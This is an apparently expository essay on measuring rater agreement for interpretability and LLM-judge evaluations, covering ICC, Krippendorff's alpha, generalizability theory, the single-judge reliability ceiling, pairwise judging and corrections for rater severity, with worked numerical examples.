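The intervals account only for the random sampling of 30 features. If a more lenient pair of graders had accepted three more features in layer 8, its share would have risen from 60 to 70 percent, and the published interval doesn't measure how likely that is. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on subjective judgment and expect errors in both directions. Two people may well catch more mistakes than one, but a joint verdict gives only a single score. If each author had graded the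 features alone before discussing them, they could have measured how often they disagreed and still benefited from the discussion.

### Grading new SAEs in 2025 and 2026

Panels like DeepMind's have become less central since then, as language models have taken over much of the grading. In 2025, Tian and colleagues described automated tests like Gemini Flash's as standard. People often have a supporting role, as in *C²R* (2026), where three annotators repeated the language model's task on 30 features to check its grading. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) avoids a new rating study by comparing the features of image-model SAEs with concepts that people have already labeled.

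Small samples remain a problem when grading is automated. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two LLM judges, blind to the architecture, graded 25 features from each of three SAEs for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. One version of the new, more compact SAE was "statistically indistinguishable" from the baseline. Each judge graded every feature three times, which reduces noise in the grades but adds no features. If the features' average grades had a standard deviation of one point, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two SAEs' mean grades would extend almost 0.6 points either way.

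In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. So even in a well-supported comparison, a new SAE could match an established one on interpretability and still have learned little more about the network than a partly random one.

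## Nine graders who barely agreed: a 2026 study of explanation ratings

The Anthropic study and the two DeepMind panels could not measure how much raters disagree, because only one person graded each feature. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) had nine people grade each of two systems and published several measures of the graders' agreement.

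The two systems answer questions about the parts of a network. Each stores statistics about every part in a fixed format called the "Manifestation Unit", and a language model, Qwen3-8B, uses them to answer. One system covers a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses pictures of faces into 512 dimensions and then rebuilds the pictures. The other covers a convolutional network (CNN), which sorts small pictures into ten classes using 224 filters. A user might ask what dimension 63 of the VAE encodes, learn that it correlates with wearing lipstick, and then ask how it relates to dimension 501. The answers are longer and more conversational than explanations of SAE features, but they serve the same purpose.

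Fifteen people took part, a mix of beginners, intermediates and experts. They graded five-turn conversations from 1 to 5 on comprehensibility, faithfulness, correctness, usefulness, specificity, trustworthiness and coherence. The VAE system received 315 evaluations and the CNN system 297, or 35 and 33 per rater if the raters shared the work equally.

The average grades were 4.01 and 4.05, and the paper cites scores above 4 as a sanity check on the answers. The standard agreement coefficients were very low, yet two raters were usually within one point of each other. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to "systematic rater calibration differences", saying that experts grade more strictly than beginners but that the raters agree about which answers are better.

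### What each coefficient counts as error

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences between the items. Its forms differ in what else they include in the total. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive them from the same split into item, rater and leftover used earlier for Ana, Ben and Chloe. If V stands for the variance of each part, then

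ICC(2,1) = V(item) / [V(item) + V(rater) + V(leftover)]

ICC(3,1) = V(item) / [V(item) + V(leftover)].

ICC(2,1) counts differences in how harshly raters grade as error, while ICC(3,1) does not. The 1 in each name means that the coefficient describes the reliability of a single rater's grades. A "k" in its place means that it describes the average of k raters' grades.

Ana, Ben and Chloe's grades show how far apart ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) can be. The total variation in their table was 48, with 24 from features, 18 from raters and 6 left over. Dividing by the degrees of freedom (2, 2 and 4) gives mean squares of 12, 9 and 1.5. The mean square for features estimates three times the feature variance plus the leftover variance, so the feature variance is (12 − 1.5)/3 = 3.5. Likewise, the rater variance is (9 − 1.5)/3 = 2.5, and the leftover variance is 1.5. ICC(2,1) is 3.5/7.5 = 0.47, while ICC(3,1)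 is 3.5/5 = 0.70. Most of the difference is due to Chloe's strictness. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both forms, because an ICC(3,1) well above ICC(2,1) suggests that raters differ systematically.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

For numerical grades, alpha measures disagreement as the squared difference between two grades. In Ana, Ben and Chloe's table, this averages 8 for two grades of the same feature and 12 for any two grades in the table, so alpha is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. If Chloe had graded everything three points higher, alpha would have been 0.73. Alpha counts her severity as error, but a reader can't tell from alpha alone that severity was the problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists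 as a drawback that the coefficient does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects.

Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance, but it treats grades as unordered labels, so grades of 4 and 5 count as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 1 and 5. The table gives the averages over the seven scales.

| Measure | Does severity count as error? | VAE | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | Yes | 0.066 | 0.060 |
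| ICC(2,k), nine raters | Yes, but averaging reduces it | 0.377 | 0.353 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Exact agreement | Yes | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Agreement within one point | Only when it leaves grades two or more points apart | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| ICC(3,1) | No | not reported | not reported |

All four coefficients in the paper count differences in severity between raters as error. Their low values could result from experts being much stricter than beginners, or from the raters having no common view of which answers were good.

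### From one rater to fifty-seven

ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) describe the same data, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. Suppose a single grade has a total variance of 1 and a reliability of ρ. The items then contribute ρ to the variance and error contributes 1 − ρ. Averaging k raters leaves the differences between items as they were but divides the error variance by k, provided that the raters' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is

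ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

A single rater's reliability was 0.046 for the comprehensibility of the VAE answers. For nine raters, the formula gives 9 × 0.046 / (1 + 8 × 0.046) = 0.30, which matches the published 0.301.

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − ρ) / [(1 − R)ρ].

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, would take about 57 raters at the VAE average of 0.066 (4 × 0.934/0.066) and about 63 at the CNN average of 0.060. The number varies widely by scale, from about 33 for the usefulness of the VAE answers to about 130 for the comprehensibility of the CNN answers.

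These numbers are rough because the ICCs are uncertain. If all nine raters graded the same 35 conversations, the 95 percent interval for a single scale with an ICC of 0.066 would run from about 0 to 0.17. About 20 raters would be enough at the upper end of that interval, but no realistic panel would be large enough at the lower end. In either case, nine raters are too few to tell these conversations apart, although a panel could need fewer raters if the conversations differed more in quality.

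### Are the experts simply stricter?

The experts gave lower grades than the beginners, by an average of 0.41 points for the VAE and 0.65 points for the CNN. But these gaps would explain the low coefficients only if they made up most of the variance in the grades.

Beginners rated the comprehensibility of the VAE answers 4.08 on average, intermediates 4.19 and experts 3.75. These averages differ from their mean by 0.07, 0.18 and −0.26. The squared differences add up to 0.105, and dividing by two gives a between-group variance of about 0.05.

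We can estimate the total variance from the agreement rates. On this scale, two raters gave the same grade 33.8 percent of the time and were within one point 81.4 percent of the time. So they were exactly one point apart 47.6 percent of the time and at least two points apart 18.6 percent of the time. The average squared difference was at least 0.476 × 1 + 0.186 × 4 = 1.22. Half of this, 0.61, is the variance among grades of the same conversation, because the difference between two grades includes the error in both. Adding the small variance between conversations brings the total to about 0.64.

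Expertise thus accounts for about 8 percent of the variance, and removing it would raise the ICC from 0.046 to 0.050. The same calculation for the other scales and for the CNN never gives an ICC above about 0.12. These estimates favour the paper's defence, because any differences of three or four points would increase the total variance and reduce the share due to expertise.

Raters at the same level could also differ in severity, and the group averages would not show this. ICC(3,1) would settle the question because it excludes every consistent difference in severity between raters, whatever its cause. Chouman and colleagues could compute it from the grades they already have. If it came out around 0.6, their defence would be right. If it stayed below 0.1, either the raters disagreed about which answers were better or the answers hardly differed in quality.

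A high ICC(3,1) seems unlikely. For it to reach even 0.5 on comprehensibility, differences in severity between raters would have to account for about 0.58 of the total variance of 0.64. The raters' average ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, and the highest and lowest of the nine averages would typically be 2.3 points apart. A range that wide, centered on 4, would extend past the top of the scale.

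The paper also argues that the raters agreed on which of the seven scales deserved higher grades. It reports Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, as 0.260 for the VAE and 0.083 for the CNN. Nine people ranking the scales at random would average a W of about 0.11. Random rankings would rarely produce a value as high as the VAE's (p ≈ 0.03), but the CNN's value is below the random average. The paper states that all groups rated coherence and specificity highest and usefulness and trustworthiness lowest, but beginners grading the CNN system put trustworthiness third and coherence fifth. Even perfect agreement about the scales would not show that the raters agreed on which answers were better.

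Stricter experts would in any case be a problem for the paper's sanity check, which relies on the average grade being above 4. The published averages match a panel with three raters at each level. Replacing one typical beginner with a typical expert would lower the averages to 3.97 and 3.98.

### A different defence, with better evidence

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) found similar disagreement among graders in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*. Their method explains the decisions of automatic controllers, such as why a greenhouse started cooling before it was too warm. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy.

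The paper attributes the low agreement partly to experts valuing different things, with theorists looking for mathematical rigor and practitioners for advice they can act on. A theorist and a practitioner who prefer different explanations disagree about the ranking rather than about how severely to grade, so ICC(3,1) would count their disagreement as error too.

Naagarajan and colleagues also asked the experts to choose between their method's explanations and those of two standard tools, LIME and SHAP. A strict rater can't mark both options down in a forced choice, so differences in strictness don't affect the results. The experts said the new method's explanation better identified the root cause 68 percent of the time against LIME and 71 percent against SHAP.

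This is reasonable evidence that the experts preferred the new method, but it doesn't show that they agreed about particular explanations. If each expert independently had a 68 percent chance of preferring the new method in every case, two experts would make the same choice only 56 percent of the time. A panel can therefore support a claim about a method even if its grades for individual explanations are unreliable. Chouman and colleagues had no such comparison, because their raters graded only the finished systems.

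### Why the raters were so often within one point

Chouman and colleagues found that grades were within one point of each other in over 75 percent of cases, which they call "strong practical agreement". On a five-point scale, raters who never read the answers can reach the same level of agreement if they all tend to give high grades.

Suppose every rater picks grades at random, giving 5 in 32 percent of cases, 4 in 42 percent, 3 in 20 percent and 2 in 6 percent. The average grade is 4.00. The chance that two raters give the same grade is

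0.32² + 0.42² + 0.20² + 0.06² = 0.322.

The chance that they are exactly one point apart is

2 × (0.32 × 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.06) = 0.461.

| | Average grade | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random raters | 4.00 | 32.2% | 78.3% |
| Actual raters, VAE | 4.01 | 32.1% | 78.4% |

I chose these shares to fit the published figures.

The actual distribution may well differ, but because of the match, the agreement rates alone are not evidence that the raters were responding to the answers. If they had used all five grades equally often, chance would have put them within one point only 52 percent of the time, and the rest of the agreement comes from grades clustering near 4.

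The CNN figures have the same explanation. Grades drawn at random, with 37 percent fives, 38 percent fours, 18 percent threes and 7 percent twos, average 4.05, the same as the real grades. Two of these random grades fall within one point of each other 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for the real ones.

Raw agreement can be much higher than chance-corrected agreement in other fields too. In *A professionally developed visual coding framework for affective video analysis*, people classified visual properties of 48 videos, such as depth of field and contrast. On average, two raters chose the same category 58 percent of the time, but the mean Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. The gap was especially large for properties whose ratings were concentrated in a few categories.

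### When the answers hardly differ

Low coefficients can result from similarity among the graded items as well as from careless rating. Suppose careful raters make errors with a variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. If they grade a mixture of good and bad explanations whose true quality has a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.2 = 0.83. If they grade only good explanations, whose true quality has a variance of 0.05, the ICC is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20.

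The VAE conversations seem to have been about this similar to each other. The same variance calculation, using the average figures for all seven scales, gives a variance of about 0.05 between conversations and at least 0.66 among the grades of one conversation, so the conversations' true averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. This is plausible, since the same language model wrote all the answers from the same kind of stored statistics.

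The raters were also fairly noisy, with a variance of 0.66, so a single grade typically missed the conversation's true average by about 0.8 points. But the same raters could have been useful on more varied material. If quality had varied with a standard deviation of one point and the noise had stayed the same, one rater's reliability would have been about 0.60 and the nine-rater average's about 0.93. The noise might have changed, though, because grades near the top of the scale have less room to vary than grades in the middle.

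Chouman and colleagues already had a source of worse answers that they could have mixed in as a control for the panel. DeepMind's JumpReLU panel also lacked this kind of control. For an automated comparison, Chouman and colleagues had given the language model the same statistics as loose prose instead of in the fixed format. On a check of whether the answers quoted statistics correctly, the prose version scored 0.7 percent for the VAE, compared with 97.9 percent for the full system.

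## Why more items cannot replace more raters: a nine-judge experiment

The nine-person panel's grades could not show how many raters are needed to compare two methods, because the two systems it graded answered questions about different networks. A much larger experiment on chatbots gives better evidence. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine LLM judges graded the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each, for a total of about 350,000 judgments. The systems were 14 language models, each run with three different prompts.

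The systems answered questions, or items, from three public chatbot tests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2). Anand built a fourth set from questions on which systems' scores differed widely. Each set had 17 to 42 items, and a slightly different group of systems answered the fourth.

The same formulas apply to comparisons of explanation methods, with methods in place of systems, features in place of items and raters in place of judges. The numbers describe chatbots and LLM judges, so they are only a rough guide to people grading explanations.

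### Eight parts of a score

Ana, Ben and Chloe graded each explanation once, which was enough to separate a feature effect, a rater effect and a leftover. Anand's design separates eight parts:

score = overall mean + s + i + j + si + sj + ij + sij + e.

| Part | What it would mean for explanation methods |
|---|---|
| s (system) | One method writes better explanations than another |
| i (item) | Some features are easier to explain |
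| j (judge) | Some raters are stricter |
| si | A method does unusually well on certain features, such as those for code |
| sj | A rater favors one method's explanations on feature after feature |
| ij | A rater who can't read code marks down every explanation of a code feature |
| sij | A rater especially likes one method's explanation of one feature |
| e (repeat) | The same rater would give a different grade next time |

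The two explanations of the tornado feature show how the sj part could arise. If GPT-4o mini always writes short, clean explanations and GPT-3.5 Turbo always adds details, a rater who values completeness will keep favoring GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a rater who dislikes clutter will keep favoring GPT-4o mini, even if the two raters are equally strict on average. Having them grade more features would not cancel out their preferences.

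### G studies and D studies

Generalizability theory estimates the variance from each source in a G study, then predicts the reliability of other designs in a D study. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) describe these in *Beyond classical metrics* as two phases of analysis rather than separate studies.

Averaging shrinks each variance in proportion to how many independent draws go into the average. With N items, J judges and R repeats, all crossed, the error in comparing systems is

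relative error = V(si)/N + V(sj)/J + V(sij)/(N × J) + V(e)/(N × J × R).

The item and judge effects are missing because they shift all systems' scores equally, as Chloe's strictness did with the three features. The generalizability coefficient is

V(s) / [V(s) + relative error].

Hard items and strict judges do matter when researchers compare a score with a fixed standard. The error is then

absolute error = relative error + V(i)/N + V(j)/J + V(ij)/(N × J),

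and putting it in place of the relative error gives the dependability coefficient.

In the Ana, Ben and Chloe example, the variances were 3.5 for features, 2.5 for raters and 1.5 for the leftover, and features were the object of measurement. The average of their three grades has a generalizability coefficient of 3.5/(3.5 + 1.5/3) = 0.88. Its dependability coefficient is 3.5/(3.5 + 2.5/3 + 1.5/3) = 0.72. A D study predicts that six raters would raise these coefficients to 0.93 and 0.84.

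The first coefficient suits rankings of methods that the same raters have graded on the same features. The second suits claims about the share of features that pass a cut-off, or comparisons with an earlier paper that used different raters.

Neither coefficient is the probability of a correct decision. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. At four pass marks, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90 to 96 percent of the time. Yet a version of the dependability coefficient made for pass marks was only 0.52 to 0.74 for the model's verdicts, and 0.54 to 0.68 even for the correct ones.

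Anand prefers to report the minimum detectable difference between two systems, because it doesn't depend on V(s), which is hard to estimate from 42 systems:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error).

The 2 is there because both systems' averages contain error. An observed gap of this size just reaches significance at the 5 percent level. A true gap of the same size would reach significance only about half the time, and the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large for an 80 percent chance.

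### The ceiling for one judge

With one judge, J is 1. As the number of items grows, every term of the relative error goes to zero except V(sj), which is not divided by N. The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches

V(s) / [V(s) + V(sj)]

and never exceeds it. Anand notes that this follows from standard algebra, and presents the measured height of the ceiling as the new result.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge estimate | Judges needed for 0.8, six-judge estimate |
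|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three repeats. The ceilings are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Arena-Hard's nine-judge ceiling is 0.69 to 0.86, so one judge might reach 0.8 after all. The interval for MT-Bench is 0.46 to 0.72.

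For MT-Bench, for example, Anand reports variances of 0.044 for s, 0.286 for si and 0.267 for sij. The published reliabilities imply about 0.029 for sj and 0.10 for e. With these values, the formulas give the following predictions.

| Design | Judgments per system | Generalizability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 1 judge | 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 30 items, 1 judge, 3 repeats | 90 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
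| 90 items, 1 judge | 90 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 30 items, 3 judges | 90 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited items, 1 judge | unlimited | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 30 items, unlimited judges | unlimited | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Three judges on 30 items do better than one judge on any number of items.

The benefit of adding judges levels off, as the last row shows, although Anand writes that only items saturate. V(si) is divided only by the number of items, so extra judges can't reduce it. With 30 items, reliability can't exceed 0.82 however many judges are added. That is barely above the target of 0.8, which is why MT-Bench seems to need 25 judges. With the 80 items of the full MT-Bench, the same variances imply that five judges are enough. With ten items, reliability can't exceed 0.61. A panel that grades only a few features therefore can't solve this problem by recruiting more experts.

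The best design therefore adds both items and judges as the number of judgments grows. For MT-Bench, Anand's best design with 120 judgments per system used 30 items and four judges, and with 1,080 it used 108 items and ten judges. Repeats were never worth the extra judgments.

### Which judges the result should hold for

Three of the nine judges were included to test how much the choice of judges matters. They were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of another judge, reached through a different provider. Anand treats the other six as the main panel because a researcher today would choose judges like them.

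Leaving out the three judges raises the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the other six judges' grades stay the same. The coefficient predicts how well one judge's scores reflect the average over a whole group of possible judges, and including weak judges in that group adds disagreement. For explanations, the group might be all interpretability researchers or only those with experience grading features, and the ceiling could differ just as much between the two.

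Rocha and colleagues call a facet random if the conclusion should extend beyond the conditions in the study, and fixed otherwise. If a researcher cares only about one judge's opinion, the judge is fixed, and that judge's preferences become part of what the grades should measure. V(sj) then counts toward the numerator instead of the error, and with enough items the reliability can get arbitrarily close to 1. The ceiling exists only because researchers usually want their results to hold for other judges.

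Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. All are smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference for one judge and 80 items. For conclusions about only the judge used, the same variances give a minimum of 0.25. An improvement of 0.3 could therefore be real for that judge without being likely to hold for another. The median improvement of 0.17 would be hard to establish even for the one judge.

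V(s) also depends on which systems are compared, and it is larger when they differ widely. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 2.8 percent of the variance on MT-Bench. With one judge, two neighboring systems in the top ten came out in the wrong order 45 to 49 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Two explainers built on similar language models could be equally hard to tell apart.

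Anand also analyzed existing human grades of 16 systems that summarize news articles. The ratio of V(sj) to V(s) was 0.34 for three experts, 0.67 for five crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges. These ratios imply single-rater ceilings of about 0.75 for an expert, 0.60 for a crowd worker and 0.88 to 0.93 for an LLM judge. The human figures come from very few people, but they suggest that a single expert has a ceiling too.

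Adding LLM judges and articles improved reliability more than it improved prediction of the experts' ranking. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Why repeating a judge is not adding one

Having a judge grade the same answer again reduces only V(e), the variation among that judge's grades of the answer. A rater who prefers long explanations will still prefer them on the second reading. In the MT-Bench table, three repeats raise the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.47, while two additional judges raise it to 0.65.

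The copied judge tests this directly. It ran on the same weights as another judge but through a different provider. The two copies differed in how they treated the systems by only 1.4 to 5.0 percent as much as distinct current models did. Counting the copies as two judges would overestimate the panel's reliability.

Different models are not fully independent either. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them, after Anand adjusted for how each judge used the scale. A human panel from one laboratory may have a similar problem if its members taught one another to read features.

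Repeats can also give a misleading estimate of V(e). At first, 99.8 percent of Anand's repeated requests returned a stored copy of the earlier response. Anand noticed that the responses had the same identifiers; otherwise, every judge would have looked perfectly consistent.

A single LLM judge under one prompt, like Anthropic's single rater, gives no information about how much judges differ. Zhu shows that KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no grades, can make this gap easy to miss. On the checklist, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although Claude got 4.7 percent of the elements wrong. In simulations with that error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

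### Better instructions in place of more judges

All the results so far come from one general rubric. Anand also had judges grade MT-Bench answers with the test's own instructions, which set a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for math, reasoning and coding. For a fair comparison, Anand reanalyzed both sets of grades using the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges.

The single-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. The minimum detectable difference fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 points on a common scale. These figures imply that the judges placed good and bad systems further apart, roughly doubling the variance between systems, while the relative error fell by only about a sixth.

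Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment which change led to the improvement, or whether a ten-point scale is better than a six-point one.

The number of items needed is very unstable when the target is close to the ceiling. Before Anand matched the two versions, the ceiling with MT-Bench's own instructions was 0.804, and one judge needed 860 items to reach 0.8. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, so no number of items was enough. A target of 0.75 requires only 77 items with one judge, or 30 with two.

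### Choosing the better answer instead of scoring it

Raters can also compare two answers and pick the better one, as the engineers and psychologists did with explanations of automatic controllers. Anand tested this pairwise format with 12 systems, four judges and 24 items. The judges compared each system's answers with those of GPT-4o mini and saw each pair in both orders. One system and five items were excluded because of missing data.

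The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. It was still 0.954 or higher after Anand removed the models from 2023, which had made the systems easier to tell apart. The lower end of the interval for the remaining models was 0.824, above every pointwise ceiling Anand estimated from the nine-judge panel.

One likely reason is that judges use the same scale differently. Suppose one judge spreads grades from 0 to 5 while another gives almost everything a 3 or a 4. They may agree completely about which answers are better, but the gap between a good system and a bad one will be much larger for the first judge. That difference counts as system-by-judge variance, and a forced choice removes much of it.

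The ceiling makes one pairwise judge look better than the minimum detectable difference does. The systems' win rates ranged from 10 to 87 percent, which makes V(s) large. V(sj) was 0.0011, with win rates on a scale from 0 to 1, so with unlimited items one judge can detect a difference of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092,

or about 9 percentage points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points.

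The judge is the main obstacle to detecting such improvements, although Anand attributes the difficulty to small effects and having only a few hundred items. With the 805 items of AlpacaEval 2, the minimum detectable difference for one judge is 9.8 points, close to the limit of 9.2 that would remain however many items were added. A second judge lowers the minimum detectable difference to 7.1. These figures are rough, because V(sj) varied enough between versions of the analysis to put the limit anywhere from 5 to 13 points.

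The pairwise format also introduces a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. In a study that always showed method A's explanation first, A's win rate would be about four points higher than in a study that balanced the order. Showing each explanation first half the time removes most of this bias with little extra work.

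### When more items are the better investment

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* is a counterexample. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, which two human raters and seven language models graded. With two raters and all four tasks, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

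The human raters largely agreed about which students wrote better. The published variances imply that a single human rater with unlimited tasks would reach a reliability of about 0.89, which is above the target of 0.8. Students who did well on one task often did less well on another, and this inconsistency made up about 60 percent of the relative error in the four-task design. One rater could reach 0.8 with eight tasks, and adding a third rater to a panel of two improved reliability only a little.

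The AI raters differed less in severity than the two humans, but they were less reliable because they disagreed more about how to rank the students. On the email tasks, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI lowered the reliability. The average then gave two thirds of the weight to the less reliable kind of rater. The formulas above assume that raters are interchangeable, so they don't predict this drop.

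The study also shows why agreement on a few items can be misleading. On the emails, a single human rater's reliability was 0.85 when the task was fixed, but fell to 0.54 when the result had to hold for other tasks. Similarly, two raters could agree closely about explanations of 20 features even if the method performs differently on the rest of the network.

### Confidence intervals that miss the judge

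A researcher who averages hundreds of grades from one judge usually computes a margin of error from the spread between items. On Anand's data, this method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, but the minimum detectable differences were 0.58 to 1.24 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that such intervals get worse as the data grow. Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three LLM judges scored each match under five wordings of the instructions. Messing then took the scores from one judge and one wording and checked how often a standard 95 percent interval contained the average over all 15 combinations.

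The intervals contained the overall average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000. More matches give a more precise estimate of one judge's opinion under one wording, so the interval narrows around that estimate instead of the panel's average.

In Messing's analysis of a safety test with three judges and 141 items, differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Judges had a large effect partly because a safety rate is an absolute level, so a strict judge changes it directly. Messing's model leaves out the system-by-judge component that sets Anand's ceiling, so the 43.8 percent can't be used to predict how well a panel would compare two systems.

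Using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error of the safety rate by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judges, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, so adding questions was the right way to reduce the error, at least until no more were available.

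### Variance in automated scores of explanations

The closest published estimates for feature explanations come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They studied automated scores of SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text collection, the passages given to the explainer, the explainer and the wording of the explanation.

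In one experiment, a language model wrote five explanations of each feature, each based on ten passages that were drawn at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. Each explanation's score measured how well a judge model could use it to pick out passages that activate the feature. The intraclass correlation between draws was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, so a feature's score depended mostly on which passages the explainer saw. Rewording an existing explanation changed the score much less, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.93.

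The average over many features was far more stable, ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 on Pythia across four text collections, including Wikipedia and computer code. Chance effects from the passages used for one feature tend to cancel out when researchers average its score with those of 200 others. So these scores are better evidence about a whole SAE than about any one of its features.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between SAE types are too small to trust, because they account for at most 11 percent of the variance in scores. But that percentage applies to individual scores, and averaging over features could still reveal a small difference between two types. Averaging would not help if one type did better on Wikipedia and another on code. The team held everything else constant when comparing types, so they could not estimate that interaction.

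The study also cannot estimate how much judges differ or whether they favor different methods, because Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Without V(sj), nobody can calculate the ceiling for a single rater of explanations.

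## What subtracting each rater's mean corrects: evidence from translation panels

Researchers who suspect that one rater is stricter than another often adjust the grades so that every rater has the same average. The best tests of this practice come from machine translation, where professional translators grade competing systems. The same arithmetic applies to grades of feature explanations, though the effects may be larger or smaller.

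### Three corrections

| Correction | Corrected score | What it makes equal across raters |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | score − rater's mean | Mean |
| Multiplication | score × overall mean / rater's mean | Mean |
| Z-score | (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation | Mean and spread |

Multiplying each rater's scores by a correction factor suits scales with a natural zero, which a grade from 1 to 10 lacks. Translation raters often mark errors, so a flawless translation scores 0. Suppose a harsh rater gives 4 error points on average and a lenient rater gives 1. Subtracting each rater's mean would change a flawless translation's score to −4 for the harsh rater and −1 for the lenient one, while multiplication would leave both at 0.

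Under the additive model, a rater's mean is

overall mean + average feature effect + rater effect + average leftover,

where the averages cover only the features that this rater graded. Subtracting it from a grade leaves

(feature effect − average feature effect) + (leftover − average leftover).

Subtracting each rater's mean removes the rater effect completely, however large it is. It also removes the average quality of the features that rater graded. This is harmless if all raters graded the same features, because the same amount is removed from each rater's scores.

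### Four small panels

Suppose Ana grades three explanations 9, 7 and 5, and Chloe grades the same three 6, 4 and 2. Their means are 7 and 4, so subtracting each rater's mean gives both of them +2, 0 and −2. Krippendorff's alpha rises from 0.24 to 1, but the ranking of the explanations stays the same.

*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a real panel of this kind, in which four raters graded the creativity of product proposals from 148 teams. The raters' average grades ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and alpha was only 0.03. After allowing for the experimental condition and the task, differences in severity between raters made up 54 percent of the variance. Removing them would raise the reliability of one rater's grade from about 0.15 to 0.32. Chouman and colleagues explained their nine graders' low coefficients the same way, and the data support that explanation for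 this panel. But correcting for severity left the team scores unchanged, because every rater had graded every team. It also couldn't change the correlations between raters' team scores, which were only 0.35 to 0.55.

Now suppose that Ana and Chloe grade different features, but each of them grades two explanations from method A and two from method B.

| Rater | Method A | Method B | Rater's mean | A's lead |
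|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 7 | 7, 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

Method A leads by 1.5 points on average. Subtracting each rater's mean takes 7 points from all of Ana's grades and 4.5 from all of Chloe's, so the lead stays at exactly 1.5. Its standard error falls from about 1.3 to 0.9 points, because Chloe's strictness no longer adds to the spread within each method. DeepMind's Gated SAE study had this balanced design, so subtraction would have left its difference of 0.13 unchanged. Multiplication would change A's lead to 1.46, because it shrinks the differences between Ana's grades and stretches those between Chloe's.

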